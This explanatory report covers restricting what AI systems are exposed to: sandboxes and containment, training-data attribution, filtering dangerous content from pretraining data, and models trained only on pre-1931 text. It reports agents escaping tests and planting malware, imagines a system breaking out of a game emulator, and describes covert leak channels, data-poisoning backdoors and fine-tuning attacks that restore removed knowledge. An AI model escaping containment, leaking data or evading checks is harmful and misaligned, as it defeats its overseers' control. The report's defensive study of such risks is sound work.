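# Controlling what AI systems are exposed to: restricted training data, sandboxes and the attribution of behaviour

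## What AI systems are exposed to and how that exposure is controlled

An AI system's exposure is everything that reaches it, during training or while it runs, and can affect its behaviour. Developers restrict exposure by selecting the data on which a model trains, and by running the model inside a sandbox, a bounded environment that limits what the system can read, change and contact, and that records what it does. Researchers also start from a behaviour and look for the inputs that contributed to it, which is called attribution. Attribution depends on the same kind of control, because measuring what a document contributed requires some way of removing that document.

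### Two routes of exposure

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a program whose output depends on billions of numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model does well on a large stock of examples, called its training data. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Post-training then shapes how the model responds. It includes fine-tuning on sample conversations that show the desired kind of answer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task is set in a reinforcement-learning environment, such as a software project with tests to pass or a mock web shop.

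After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, and anything new reaches it as run-time input. This includes the user's prompt, the operator's standing instructions, files, search results, web pages and error messages from other programs. The amount of input grows quickly when the model works as an agent, acting over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser, because each action returns a result that can change the next action. In a test, software called a harness passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls.

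Closing one of these routes leaves the other open. Disconnecting a model from the internet stops new pages from reaching it, but whatever it learned from old pages is still in its parameters. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that extracted phone numbers and usernames from language models with no access to the original documents. An offline model may similarly be able to describe known weaknesses in the software that confines it, using what it learned in training. Conversely, if a developer removes a subject from the training data, a file that a user uploads can still expose the model to it.

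Reinforcement learning exposes an AI system through both routes at once. A web page that an agent opens during a training task is a run-time input, and if the attempt scores well, the page also influences the model's parameters. A gap in the isolation of a training environment can therefore let an agent act on the outside world during training and also make it more likely to look for such gaps later.

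### Preventing harm and making experiments interpretable

People restrict what AI systems are exposed to for two reasons: to prevent a system from tampering with its surroundings without authorization, and to maintain the integrity of what researchers observe while they test it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), an early paper on the subject, included both in its description of containment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks.

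Preventing harm was a largely hypothetical concern in 2016 but is now a practical one. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI safety institute and OpenAI disclosed on the same day in August 2026 that agents had acted outside their tests. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

The other purpose, which is easier to neglect, is to establish what explains a model's behaviour. Suppose a model solves a difficult mathematics problem. The result is evidence of recall or lookup if the solution was in its training data or could easily be found by searching, and of something closer to discovery if not. The transcript may look the same either way, and only control over exposure, or a reliable record of it, can separate the explanations. The threat model in *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud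 and Murillo, 2026) therefore covers attacks that corrupt the test apparatus or the evidence it produces, as well as damage outside the sandbox.

A measure can serve one purpose and do nothing for the other. Air-gapping a computer, which means physically disconnecting it from all networks, makes it much harder for a system to reach anyone outside, but does not stop the system from rewriting the log file that researchers will read.

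The purposes can also conflict. Operators can prevent a persuasive system from talking them into releasing it by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy accepted that this would work, but objected that it would make the system "much harder to develop and study". A researcher who wants to know how an agent behaves when it has a browser and a long task learns almost nothing from multiple-choice answers. Lifting the restriction makes the experiment informative again but also brings back the risk.

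### The counterfactual effect of an input

When we say that an input caused a behaviour, we are making a claim about what would have happened without that input. The input's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it.

Write B(D, E, s) for the behaviour, expressed as a number: 1 if the model reveals a certain phone number and 0 if it does not, for instance, or the share of test questions it answers correctly. D is the training data from all stages. E is the environment in which the model runs, including every run-time input and the tools it can use. The letter s stands for the random seed, the number from which a computer derives all the chance events in the process. These include the starting values of the parameters, the order in which training examples arrive, and the draw among likely next words whenever the model writes.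 For an input X that belongs to the training data, the counterfactual effect is

average over s of [ B(D, E, s) − B(D without X, E, s) ]

and for an input X that belongs to the environment it is

average over s of [ B(D, E, s) − B(D, E without X, s) ].

Suppose a researcher trains ten models, each with a different seed, on data that include a web page containing a phone number, and eight of them reveal the number when prompted. If only one of ten models trained on the same data without the page reveals it, the estimated effect of the page is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. If the number were instead in a file on an agent's computer, the researcher would delete the file and run the same trained model again. The formula would be almost identical, but rerunning a model takes far less computation than retraining it, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call typically prohibitive in *Distributional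 Training Data Attribution*.

The average over s is there because two training runs on identical data will generally produce different models, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress. Comparing a single model trained with X to a single model trained without it therefore mixes the effect of X with chance. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from the starting values and the make-up of training batches was often larger than the influence of an individual example. *MAGIC* (2025) concludes that variation due to training randomness cannot be attributed to any piece of data. It also separates two questions: how new models would turn out on average if someone retrained them without X, and how one particular model, already in use, would have turned out without X. Someone investigating an incident usually needs to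 answer the second question, which requires holding the randomness fixed and changing only the data.

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison directly on small models. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters each. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. The researchers measured how often a model correctly predicted the next token (a word or word fragment) of the document. For one old press release, set entirely in capital letters, models that had trained on it scored 65 percentage points higher than models that had not. For a formulaic notice about stock options, the gap was under 4 points. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the same definition and likewise treats a large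 gap as a sign that good performance on a text comes from exposure to it in training.

The stock-option notice had a low score because the collection contained many near-copies, so a model trained without one copy still learned the template from the others. A document's score can therefore be low even when the model has learned its contents thoroughly. Letting X be the whole group of near-copies, and removing them together, avoids this problem.

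In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between training runs. The whole spread of outcomes therefore matters when studying rare bad behaviour, because a training process that produces harmless models on average may still produce a harmful one in one run out of fifty.

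Having two routes of exposure complicates attribution further. Singh and colleagues discuss robot-control models with a backdoor. Someone has poisoned the training data so that the robot performs its normal tasks well until a trigger appears, and then deviates. Removing either the poisoned examples or the trigger prevents the deviation. By the formulas above, each input has the full effect, so the two effects add up to more than the behaviour they explain and cannot be treated as shares of a fixed total. An input's effect also depends on which other inputs are present. The poisoned examples have no effect on the deviation in any test that lacks the trigger, so a researcher who ran only such tests would wrongly conclude that they don't contribute to it.

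### From confined programs to contained AI

The problem of running untrusted programs is much older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else owns. He thought engineers already knew how to stop the program from reading the customer's other files. It was harder to stop it from passing the confidential data to the program's owner, which he named the confinement problem.

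Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the channel they use. The service might write to storage that its owner can read later, such as a temporary file. It might misuse a legitimate channel, for example by encoding a few bits of the customer's data in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to see. Or it might use a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can send a signal by varying how heavily it computes, and another program can receive it by measuring how fast the machine runs. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop all these leaks, but Lampson judged this impractical, since even opening a file can send a signal. He proposed instead that every program the service calls must be either trusted or also confined, and that the customer should determine what goes into the remaining channels. Where that is impractical,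 one can instead limit how much leaks.

Later work developed practical methods of confinement. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, rewrote the machine code of an untrusted module so that it could not write or jump outside its own portion of memory, a technique also known as sandboxing. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, confined the helper programs that web browsers used to open downloaded files, by intercepting their requests to the operating system and blocking the dangerous ones. They reasoned that an adversary might have written the files and that the helpers were too complex to be free of bugs. An AI agent that reads web pages is in much the same position. Its sandbox typically combines descendants of these methods, such as virtual machines, with an allowlist of destinations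 it may contact.

The AI literature added the possibility that a contained program might itself search for a way out. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy imagined a capable system trained only to get a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players had already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code inside the game. To the system, such bugs would be part of the world. If it gained points by breaking out of the game, it might try to gain more by breaking out of the emulator into the computer underneath, without any hostility. The three researchers proposed that a container should block unintended channels, protect logs from the system they describe, reset the hardware after each test, and take all randomness from an explicit seed so that researchers can replay a run exactly. The explicit seed also lets an experimenter control the s in the formulas.

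*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), by the same three researchers, grades containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much it hinders developers. It reasonably assumes that competing laboratories will not use measures that severely hamper their work. It also reports, from public records of software flaws, that every major sandboxing and virtualization product it examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The paper treats what a system learns from as part of its containment, because books on psychology or manuals for the surrounding software would make it easier for the system to invent an attack. It considers withholding such material feasible because researchers control all the information that a contained system learns from. That was a fair assumption for a program that learns by playing Atari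 games, but it is a poor one for models that pretrain on a large part of the public web, where no one has read all the training data and the manuals are mostly present unless somebody filters them out.

Others doubted that containment could work at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus among researchers that confinement is impossible to maintain, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because it rules out a universal detector of harmful programs, which confinement in Lampson's sense doesn't need. Such confinement limits what a program can send out, whatever the program does. The record of vulnerabilities is a better argument for the sceptics, and the 2017 guidelines largely accept this argument.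 They recommend layering several different kinds of barrier, and present containment as a tool for testing systems until developers can make them safe by other means.

Regulators also use the word "sandbox" for a limited trial of a new product, which a public authority supervises under agreed conditions so that the firm can test the product and the authority can learn from it. Singh and colleagues cite the UK Financial Conduct Authority's scheme and the provisions of the EU's AI Act. A regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, but it does not by itself validate a system technically. It also need not isolate any software, so a firm can take part while its model runs on an ordinary server with full internet access. From here on, "sandbox" means the technical kind.

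## Removing selected content from training data

A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge can remove the relevant text from the data before training, since a sandbox cannot remove what a model has already learned. The usual alternative is to train on everything and suppress the knowledge afterwards, either by teaching the model to refuse certain questions or by "unlearning", which is further training that aims to disrupt what the model knows about a subject. Anyone who can change the model's parameters can usually undo these measures with a little fine-tuning. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

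### How a filtering pipeline works

Pretraining collections hold hundreds of millions of documents, and judging them all with a large language model would take a lot of compute. Developers therefore filter in stages, starting with the test that needs the least compute. By 2025 several large developers had said they filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, but had not published precise details. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published theirs in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

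The first step is to define what to remove, which might be a dangerous subject, discussion of AI itself, or everything written after a certain date. The definition usually consists of labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 scientific papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and viral vectors. Experts wrote the questions to test proxy knowledge, which is related to what someone building a biological weapon would need but fairly harmless in itself.

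Next, a large language model went through 15,231 of the papers, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and checked each term again for relevance. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, leaving 6,178. Any document containing two or more of these terms became a candidate for removal. This plain text search cleared more than 90% of the documents without further review.

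A smaller language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then estimate the probability that each candidate is a target. The researchers removed candidates with an estimated probability above about 0.01, keeping only those rated very unlikely to be targets. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers compared two versions of the pipeline. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every candidate, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those used in annealing, a final training phase on a smaller selection richer in scientific and instructional text. The weak filter handled the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered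 models and, under the weak filter, replaced the removed documents with other scientific ones. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing the target text with other text, which differs slightly from the effect of deleting it.

The last step is to test the trained model for both the withheld knowledge and general ability. Testing for missing knowledge is difficult because a model can guess. On the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a second version that never shows the model the choices together, and researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

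### Recall, precision and rare targets

A filter's recall is the share of target documents that it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that were targets. When targets are rare, a filter can have excellent recall but poor precision, even if it misclassifies only a small share of documents.

Suppose a collection holds one billion documents, of which 0.1%, or one million, are targets. A filter with 99% recall removes 990,000 of them and leaves 10,000 in. If it also has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly removes 1% of clean documents, it discards about 10 million of the 999 million clean ones. Its precision is then 990,000 divided by roughly 10.98 million, or about 9%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of targets in the collection,

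precision = r p / ( r p + f (1 − p) ).

A second stage can raise precision but lower recall. If a classifier reviews the flagged documents and confirms 98% of the targets but only 5% of the clean ones, the pipeline discards about 500,000 clean documents instead of 10 million, and precision rises to 66%. But the number of targets left in the data rises from 10,000 to nearly 30,000, because the classifier fails to confirm 2% of the flagged targets and cannot recover those the word list missed.

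In tests, the word list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% and a precision between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set. These precision figures do not apply to the web, because more than a third of the test documents were targets. Another version of the pipeline gives a rougher but more relevant estimate. It removed only documents that the classifier rated as more likely than not to be targets, which made up 0.94% of the pretraining documents, against 8.42% for the word list alone. If the classifier was about right, only one in nine of the documents that the word list removed was a target, which is close to the precision in the worked example.

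Whether 10,000 remaining documents matter depends on how much a model can learn from them, and even a small amount of text may be enough. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an early case in which researchers could elicit basic French from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, even though it was trained on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French.

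### What filtering achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

The filtered models scored much lower on the withheld subject and about the same on everything else. Random guessing would score about 25% on either biology test in the table. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training data | Withheld biology, multiple choice | Withheld biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
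|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

When the models could not compare the choices, they scored at about chance. The higher multiple-choice scores may reflect remaining clues in the choices as well as remaining knowledge. The general scores support the claim that filtering did little harm, but not that it helped. Almost all of the weak filter's advantage comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each row describes a single trained model, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

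The more important result is that the filtered models resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the papers that had defined the forbidden subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Their resistance lasted throughout, over ten times longer than that of models protected by the best existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that text on the forbidden subject scrambles its internal activity. It soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

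The attack needed little compute in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text is harder to obtain than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. This is plausible for specialised laboratory knowledge, but less so for a subject on which anyone can download thousands of articles.

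Filtering did not stop the models from using the information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking did impair this ability, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. A filtered model can therefore still get the withheld information while in use, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the text without the model's help. That is less reassuring if the model is an agent that can find and combine many documents faster than the person could. The same property could be useful to a company that runs its own model, which could keep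 sensitive material in a separate database and supply it only to trusted users.

Filtering also seems to work better at removing knowledge than at removing general tendencies. Two other groups, led by Maini and by Li, filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. Both suggested that a model may need to see some bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which do not require precise information. A technical fact, however, appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has never seen it cannot easily work it out.

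### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter discards an entire page even if only one paragraph covers the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford measured how much other text this removes, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. In their collection of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them would therefore discard roughly as much non-medical text as medical text, and would still leave short medical passages in the rest of the collection.

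Rathi and Radford's token filter targets medical tokens within each document. One version, loss masking, keeps these tokens as context but never trains the model to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces them with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees them. Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters at many filter settings, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

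Labelling individual tokens is difficult because hardly any labelled examples exist. The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had another model describe each feature of an existing autoencoder and pick out the medical ones. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far above their average. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one of the features responded to it at all, and they repeated this step until it added no more tokens. The rule for neighbours can catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not only the last word.

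Running this procedure over an entire training collection would cost too much, so it was used to label about eight million tokens, and a small classifier was trained to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions, since only the context shows whether "virus" refers to an infection or a computer program. It matched the labels on about 89% of tokens. Further experiments showed that even a small increase in errors makes filtering noticeably weaker, although a lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier if the developer can accept losing more harmless text and training a larger model.

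The headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford took a model trained on filtered data and measured its loss on medical text, that is, how badly it predicted that text. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

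For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. After all its training, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that developers worry about are much larger.

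The exact 7,000-fold figure deserves less weight than the trend. Computation in this series of models grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have a little over 20 million parameters. The smallest model trained had 61 million, so the figure appears to be extrapolated from a fitted curve. It also does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the token-removal model needed about 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, to catch up with the unfiltered model.

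Question-answering tests support the conclusion that the filtered models lacked medical ability. These models scored near chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media. The token-removal model could still be trained to refuse medical questions, despite having learned so little about medicine. After identical refusal training, it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse correctly, a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

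### Training against the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make use of the documents their filter removed. They had a language model rewrite the removed biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the training data, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the false papers often raised its score on the withheld subject, perhaps because the model picked up enough of the vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions.

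Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler idea. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the target. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, from ordinary training, and kept the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting this text. Leaving aside the details of the optimizer, the program that carries out the updates, the two kinds of step are

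ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(retained text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c η ∇L(removed text)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η for the size of a step, and c for the strength of suppression. The second step is called gradient ascent because it climbs towards a higher loss. Used after training, it tends to damage a model's general abilities. Glarou and Jaggi found that this damage was limited when ordinary training continued between the suppression steps.

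They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about one billion parameters, this took 100,000 tokens after document filtering, 150,000 after document filtering followed by RMU, 230,000 after token filtering, and 2.09 million after suppression. Suppression required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, up from three times in their smallest models. Loss on general text hardly changed, though the suppressed model did somewhat worse on biology questions than the document-filtered one.

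However, every model recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model had trained on. The method's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared by the end of a longer attack. The experiment used one pretraining run per setting, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with the random seed.

Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens here but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and a model can probably improve quickly at this by picking up the papers' style and common vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required particular facts. The experiments also differed in their targets and model sizes, so their token counts are comparable only within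 each experiment.

A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows how a test taken before an attack can mislead. An optimizer maintains running averages of past updates, and in the main experiments they kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used shared averages, the model looked far worse at medicine at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra drop vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model's performance in biology also suffered much more.

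Mistakes by the classifier also do more harm with suppression. When a filter wrongly removes a harmless document, the model normally just misses a chance to learn from it, but if that document ends up in the suppression set, the model is trained against it. A suppressed model cannot replace a filtered one for a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves without certain documents, because those documents influenced the suppressed model's parameters.

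### Legitimate text that filters remove

A filter wrongly removes some kinds of harmless text more often than others. The biological word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", so the strong filter would remove an ordinary article explaining how vaccines produce lasting immunity if it used both terms.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked for such patterns in filters that target offensive content. They ran four widely used pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and compared how often each filter flagged sentences that mentioned different groups of people. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two are trained classifiers. The list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender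 people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women, 47.3% of those that mentioned men, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show what share of all such sentences the filters would remove from the web. A high figure reflects which filter was responsible as much as how often a group is affected. The results also varied by filter. The list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and the two classifiers flagged few of the Central American sentences. Most of the unevenness among the pretraining filters comes from one word list that ignores context. That list matters because developers used it to prepare C4, a well-known training collection.

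Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This is not an estimate of the filters' precision across the web, because there were only two annotators and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. Their reasons still show what filtering can remove. For example, one classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart, which an annotator wanted to keep because people with the condition might need it.

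The filters also let through much of what they were meant to catch. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, another automated system, designed to check a model's inputs and outputs while it runs, marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning. A broader word list might catch more of these sentences but would probably remove more harmless text.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

These filters all assume that text which teaches a model something unwanted can be recognised by its content. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this is an approximation, since some text can improve an ability without containing the relevant knowledge. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which a model acquires a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it.

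Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) how a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After discarding any output that was not a plain sequence of numbers, they used the rest to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same underlying model without the instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change. Harmful tendencies could pass from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

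The effect depends on the teacher and student starting with the same or very similar parameters. When the researchers used unrelated models, the trait generally did not carry over. They also gave a mathematical argument for why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical parameters and the teacher's then change slightly. If the student takes a sufficiently small training step to imitate the teacher, on any inputs, its parameters move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. This can change the student's behaviour on subjects absent from the training data. The argument fails when the starting parameters differ, because the same numbers no longer correspond to the same internal changes.

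The trait also appeared only when the student trained on the numbers, not when researchers put them in its prompt. Ordinary human writing does not meet these conditions, so the finding does not undermine the removal of biology papers from web data. It matters when developers fine-tune a model on text from a closely related model, which is common in post-training. A filter that checks only the text cannot detect the trait in such cases, so developers also need to record which model wrote the text.

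## Restricting training data to separate discovery from recall

If a model produces an idea that left no trace in its training data, it cannot have recalled it. Removing an idea by filtering for subject requires a filter that catches every text that reveals it. A cutoff date is simpler in principle, because nothing written before 1913 reports a discovery made in 1920.

Inferring discovery rather than recall requires a corpus that really ends at the cutoff, post-training that does not bring later knowledge back in, and prompts that do not give the answer away. The people who score the answers can also supply some of the knowledge without meaning to, for example by drawing a thousand answers and keeping the one that most resembles the textbook. Some ideas were also in print before the work that made them famous, so a model can recall a half-forgotten precursor even when nothing has leaked.

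### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States.

They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on recent web pages. On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin overall, though about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from scanning errors and a different mix of subjects.

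The researchers also used the twin design to test programming, which no text from 1930 could have taught. They tested several pairs of old-text and web-text models of increasing size on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts at each exercise, and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The old-text models did far worse than the web-text models but improved slowly with scale.

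All their correct solutions were either one-line programs or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understood inverse functions. That is possible, but a model that copied the example with small random changes might also find the answer in 100 attempts. The test makes recall of Python from pretraining an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how much the model worked out, since the prompt contained nearly the whole solution.

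Another test measured how surprising the model found later events. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model that had read nothing about those decades would show this pattern. But so would a model that had read about a few of the events, and part of the rise may come from newer vocabulary in the descriptions.

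### How later text gets into an old corpus

Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier designed to detect anachronistic word sequences, but some later text got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", although the filtering did not fully achieve that aim.

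Later text can enter the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. Transcription also causes trouble, because every page from before 1931 has to be converted from a scan. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI systems read the scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the restriction is meant to keep out.

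While assembling 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 for *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) examined how unreliable dates can be. A check of about 4,000 scanned documents found 13 from a lending collection of modern editions, and the recorded dates had flagged none of them. A separate literary library sorted works by the period of the original, so later translations were classed as old text. Kocur estimates that later text from this library still makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus. Even the lower rate would be about 100 million tokens in a corpus the size of talkie's.

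Searching the text itself for signs of a later date produces false alarms. One old encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289. A genuine document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because that was when a loan would be paid off.

### Teaching a model to converse without modern examples

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The usual remedy, fine-tuning on modern conversations, would teach it modern facts and habits. Levine and colleagues instead built their first fine-tuning examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the answers it preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of fine-tuning used conversations between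 talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

This affected the model's behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. In *Introducing talkie*, a note on the release, Willison (2026) considers the base model, but not the chat version, free of material from modern systems. The base model is therefore the safer choice for a test of discovery, although it is harder to question.

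In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further to keep modern language out. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly books from Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They also built their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that its vocabulary would come entirely from the historical corpus.

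For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues required every answer to use only words from a given historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in an answer also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded answers that broke these rules, with some allowance for scanning errors and different forms of the same word. Claude Opus wrote questions to match the first 1,000 answers, and human reviewers checked them for modern knowledge. The researchers then used these pairs to teach TypewriterLM itself to write questions for other answers, and kept 287,860 pairs that a language model judged coherent.

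The answers are therefore much closer to the period than talkie's, though modern models still influenced the questions and the selection. A vocabulary check also cannot detect a modern idea expressed in old words. The restriction did not reduce conversational ability much. The two fine-tuned versions of TypewriterLM won 46.5% and 42.0% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on freely written modern answers.

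### Testing a cutoff with 2,344 events

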